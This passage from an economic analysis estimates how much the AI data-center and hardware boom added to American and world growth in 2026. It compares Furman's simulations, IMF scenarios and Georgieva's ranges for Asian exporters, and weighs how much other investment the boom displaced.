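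Furman's new estimate works out at about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, much lower than some earlier figures. Fortune (2025) reported his earlier calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) thought AI investment and gains in technology shares probably explained a third of growth toward the end of 2025. Growth averaged about 2.4 percent at an annual rate in the second half of that year, so a third would be 0.8 points.

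Imports probably explain much of the difference. The 92 percent appears to be investment's contribution before subtracting imported equipment. Subtracting imports at Furman's share of 75 percent would cut Jackson's estimate of 0.5 points for 2025 to about 0.13, if he had not already subtracted them. Furman's simulation without the stock market implies about 0.15 points a year.

### From the level of output to growth in 2026

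Furman's figures of 0.3 and 0.6 percent measure how much larger the economy is because of the AI boom, not how much faster it grew in 2026. The gain built up over about two years, so subtracting all 0.6 points from one year's growth would count part of it in the wrong year.

If the gain in output rose evenly from zero in mid-2024 to 0.6 percent in mid-2026, it would have averaged about 0.3 percent in 2025 and 0.6 percent in 2026. Without the boom, output would have been lower by those amounts in both years, so growth in 2026 would have been lower by only the difference, 0.3 percentage points.

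Growth without AI also depends on when the boom disappears. The table applies the same even path to the IMF's forecast of 2.3 percent for the United States.

| What happens to the boom | Output lost in 2025 (percent) | Output lost in 2026 (percent) | US growth in 2026 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never begins | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Its effect stops growing at the end of 2025 | 0 | 0.15 | about 2.2 |
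| It vanishes at the start of 2026 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

A sudden end does the most harm to growth because two years of gains disappear at once. The third row covers the case where the AI bubble bursts, while growth "without the AI boom" normally means the first row. The even path is a simplification. If spending rose faster in 2026 than before, as the IMF staff's surprise suggests, the boom added somewhat more than 0.3 points to growth that year.

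The effect on world growth equals the US figures multiplied by the US share of world output, which is roughly 15 percent at purchasing power parity and 26 percent at market exchange rates.

| Effect of the boom inside the United States | US (percent) | World, PPP weights | World, market rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of output, data centers only | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Level of output, with the stock market | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
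| Growth in 2026, data centers only | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Growth in 2026, with the stock market | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On the headline measure, the American part of the boom added about 0.05 percentage points to world growth in 2026, even with the stock market included. If that were AI's only effect, world growth without the boom would still have been about 3.05 percent. Most of the effect on the world must therefore come from the countries that sell AI equipment.

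### Adding the hardware exporters

The imports that limit the gain in the United States are other countries' exports, so the missing part of the gain can be estimated from Furman's figures. Imported equipment makes up about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 percent of American GDP. The United States produces 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so these imports equal about 0.26 percent of world output.

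At PPP, the United States accounts for 15 percent of world output, which would make the gain 0.15 percent. But prices in Taiwan and South Korea are only about half as high as American ones, so PPP roughly doubles the weight of what they produce and raises the gain to about 0.3 percent. Half of the gain falls in 2026, as before, which adds 0.13 points to growth at market rates and 0.15 at PPP. Including the American part, the total is about 0.2 points on either measure.

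This doesn't count the same output twice, because Furman has already removed the imports from the American figure. But it counts each dollar of imports as a dollar of extra production, which overstates the extra production when chip prices are rising.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out data centers built by Chinese, European and Gulf companies, and the part of their higher wages that workers in Taiwan and South Korea spend at home. These omissions probably don't exactly cancel the effect of higher chip prices, which make the estimate too high.

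Georgieva's ranges for Asia provide a check. 金融界 reported them as 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points of growth for advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points for emerging ones. Asia's advanced economies produce about 7.5 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, and its emerging economies produce about 34 percent.

| | Share of world output (percent, PPP) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
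| Advanced Asia | 7.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Emerging Asia | 34 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| United States, from Furman's estimate | 15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total effect on world growth | | about 0.15 | 0.40 |

This gives world growth of 2.7 to 2.95 percent without the boom. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from emerging Asia, where China and India produce more than four fifths of the output. Georgieva said on October 7 that both countries import more AI hardware than they export, according to 央广网. Her upper figure of 0.8 points therefore probably fits Malaysia or Thailand better than China or India. If China and India gained 0.2 points and the rest of emerging Asia 0.8, the region's gain would add about 0.1 points to world growth, and the boom's total contribution would again be close to 0.2 points.

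Her ranges already include Asian sales to American companies, so they replace the estimate based on American imports and can't be added to it. They also include Asia's own data centers, which the import figures don't. It isn't clear whether she meant growth in 2026 alone or in a typical year of the boom.

Estimating the AI boom's contribution to growth from trade totals would give a far larger and less reliable figure. Georgieva also said that AI hardware and related products make up more than a tenth of world goods trade, which would be about $2.5 trillion a year, or roughly 2 percent of world output. But trade figures count many chips more than once, and much of this trade existed before the boom.

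### Estimates from economic models

In the IMF's favorable scenario from January, extra investment of nearly 0.4 percent of world output over two years raises output by 0.3 percent in the first year. The boom so far is about as large. The American spending that Furman counts as above trend comes to about 0.34 percent of world output at market exchange rates, also built up over about two years. The IMF simulated adding investment rather than removing it, but applying the result in reverse suggests that growth in 2026 would have been 0.3 points lower without AI, or 0.15 points lower if the effect is spread over two years. That would have put world growth at 2.8 to 2.95 percent.

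The unfavorable scenario, which Adrian and Gourinchas cited in January, lowers world growth by 0.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from October's forecast gives 2.7 percent. But the scenario describes investors losing confidence after the boom has begun. Without the boom, share prices would have had less far to fall, and companies would not have borrowed against AI profits.

The October report also has a scenario in which companies invest more in AI than in the baseline, and productivity rises more and sooner. By 2029, world output is 0.6 percent higher than in the baseline, with the largest gains in the United States and Asia. China's output is 0.7 percent higher because of domestic investment and its central place in Asian supply chains. Spread evenly over three years, the world gain adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The baseline already includes a good deal of AI, so these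 additional gains don't measure the boom's effect so far.

In *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), a box in its June forecast, the World Bank similarly expects AI to support growth in the near term mainly through investment, especially in advanced economies, and later through productivity. Its scenarios for the 2030s range from modest gains to a transformation of the economy.

Furman's simulation leaves out AI's effect on productivity, which could change the estimates for 2026. If AI had already made ordinary businesses much more efficient, growth without it would have been lower than the simulation implies. The evidence so far suggests that the omission makes little difference. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. It concluded that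 AI's effects on total productivity growth appear small and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most of the analysis dates from June, and AI use is growing quickly. Furman sees signs of a small gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

His simulations also show that the effect on growth fades when spending levels off. If data center spending stays at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, the rate it should reach by the end of 2026, American output will be about 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028, compared with 0.3 percent now. That increase adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. If spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the gain in output reaches 0.7 percent.

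If the data center boom ended and the AI gains in share prices disappeared, American growth would be about half a point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. Capital Economics, a research firm, also expects a retreat in AI investment to slow American growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services holds up. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, the firm's economists pointed to long project timelines and limited hiring by technology companies, and thought Taiwan and South Korea were more exposed. Their greater exposure fits the estimates above, in which most of the effect on world growth is outside the United States.

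### Where the money and workers would have gone

All of these numbers may be too large. Without data centers, electricians would have wired houses and factories, and investors would have put their money into something else. Interest rates and electricity prices would also have been lower, which would have helped other industries. Furman guessed that such effects might make up for about half of what the United States gained from AI, Fortune reported in 2025.

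American investment data are consistent with that guess. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 percent. That 0.7-point drop is about half the size of the 1.3-point rise in AI spending above trend. The decline is clearer in construction, where cost-adjusted spending over the past year fell 13 percent on nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power facilities, and 22 percent on factories.

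Some of that would have happened anyway. Factory construction had been unusually high because of government subsidies, many cities have more offices than they need, and tariffs and the war made companies cautious. Higher interest rates also have causes besides AI. So the 0.7 points are better read as an upper limit on what AI displaced.

Furman's new estimate of 0.6 percent already includes part of the correction implied by his old guess, because FRB/US accounts for higher interest rates and the investment they discourage. It would therefore also be wrong to cut the estimate in half. The model probably captures shortages of particular things, such as transformers, grid connections and electricians, less well. Some further reduction may be right for the United States, but the American part adds only 0.05 points to world growth, so even removing it entirely would change little.

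The objection matters more for Asia, because the import calculation does not subtract what exporters would otherwise have produced, and Georgieva's ranges do not appear to either. Memory plants in South Korea were running at full capacity. Without orders from data centers, they would have sold more chips to phone and computer makers at lower prices, and would still have produced some of their output.

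But workers and machines can't always move. A server factory in Taiwan has few other uses, and without server orders its owners might not have built anything else. When an economy has idle workers or unused capacity, extra orders add to output instead of displacing other production. Furman says the American economy is already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, so displacement should be strong there. Strong displacement is harder to reconcile with Taiwan's growth, which was 8.8 percent in 2025 and is forecast at 10.7 percent in 2026. The whole economy could hardly grow that fast if AI orders had mainly drawn people out of equally productive jobs.

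The war weakens the objection in another way. In a normal year without AI spending, central banks could cut interest rates until other investment took its place. In 2026, they would have been less worried about inflation without AI, but energy prices would still have been rising, so they might have hesitated to cut rates. Companies facing expensive fuel and an uncertain war might also have held off on investing.

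If other activity had replaced half of the Asian gain of 0.15 points, AI's total effect would be about 0.12 points, and world growth without it would round to 3.0 percent. The effect could also be larger than 0.2 points. Technology profits helped calm financial markets, and in April's adverse scenario tighter credit and higher inflation expectations together reduced growth by nearly 0.4 points. If the absence of AI had caused half of that loss, growth would have been about 2.7 percent. Some of that loss overlaps with the stock market effect that Furman already counted, so 2.7 percent is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

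| Method | World growth in 2026 without the boom (percent, PPP) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| April and October forecasts compared | 2.8 to 3.1 | Removes only AI spending beyond April's assumptions, and can't separate it from other news |
| Furman's US estimate alone | about 3.05 | Leaves out the countries that make the hardware |
| Furman's estimate plus US hardware imports | about 2.9 | Treats higher chip prices as output and ignores data centers elsewhere |
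| Furman's estimate plus Georgieva's ranges for Asia | 2.7 to 2.95 | The upper figure probably does not apply to China and India |
| IMF's favorable AI scenario in reverse | 2.8 to 2.95 | Includes some productivity gains, and IMF staff designed it for another purpose |
| IMF's AI correction scenario | 2.7 | Describes a loss of confidence, not a world in which the boom never began |
| Furman's estimate plus half of the Asian gain | about 3.0 | The share that other activity would have replaced is a guess |
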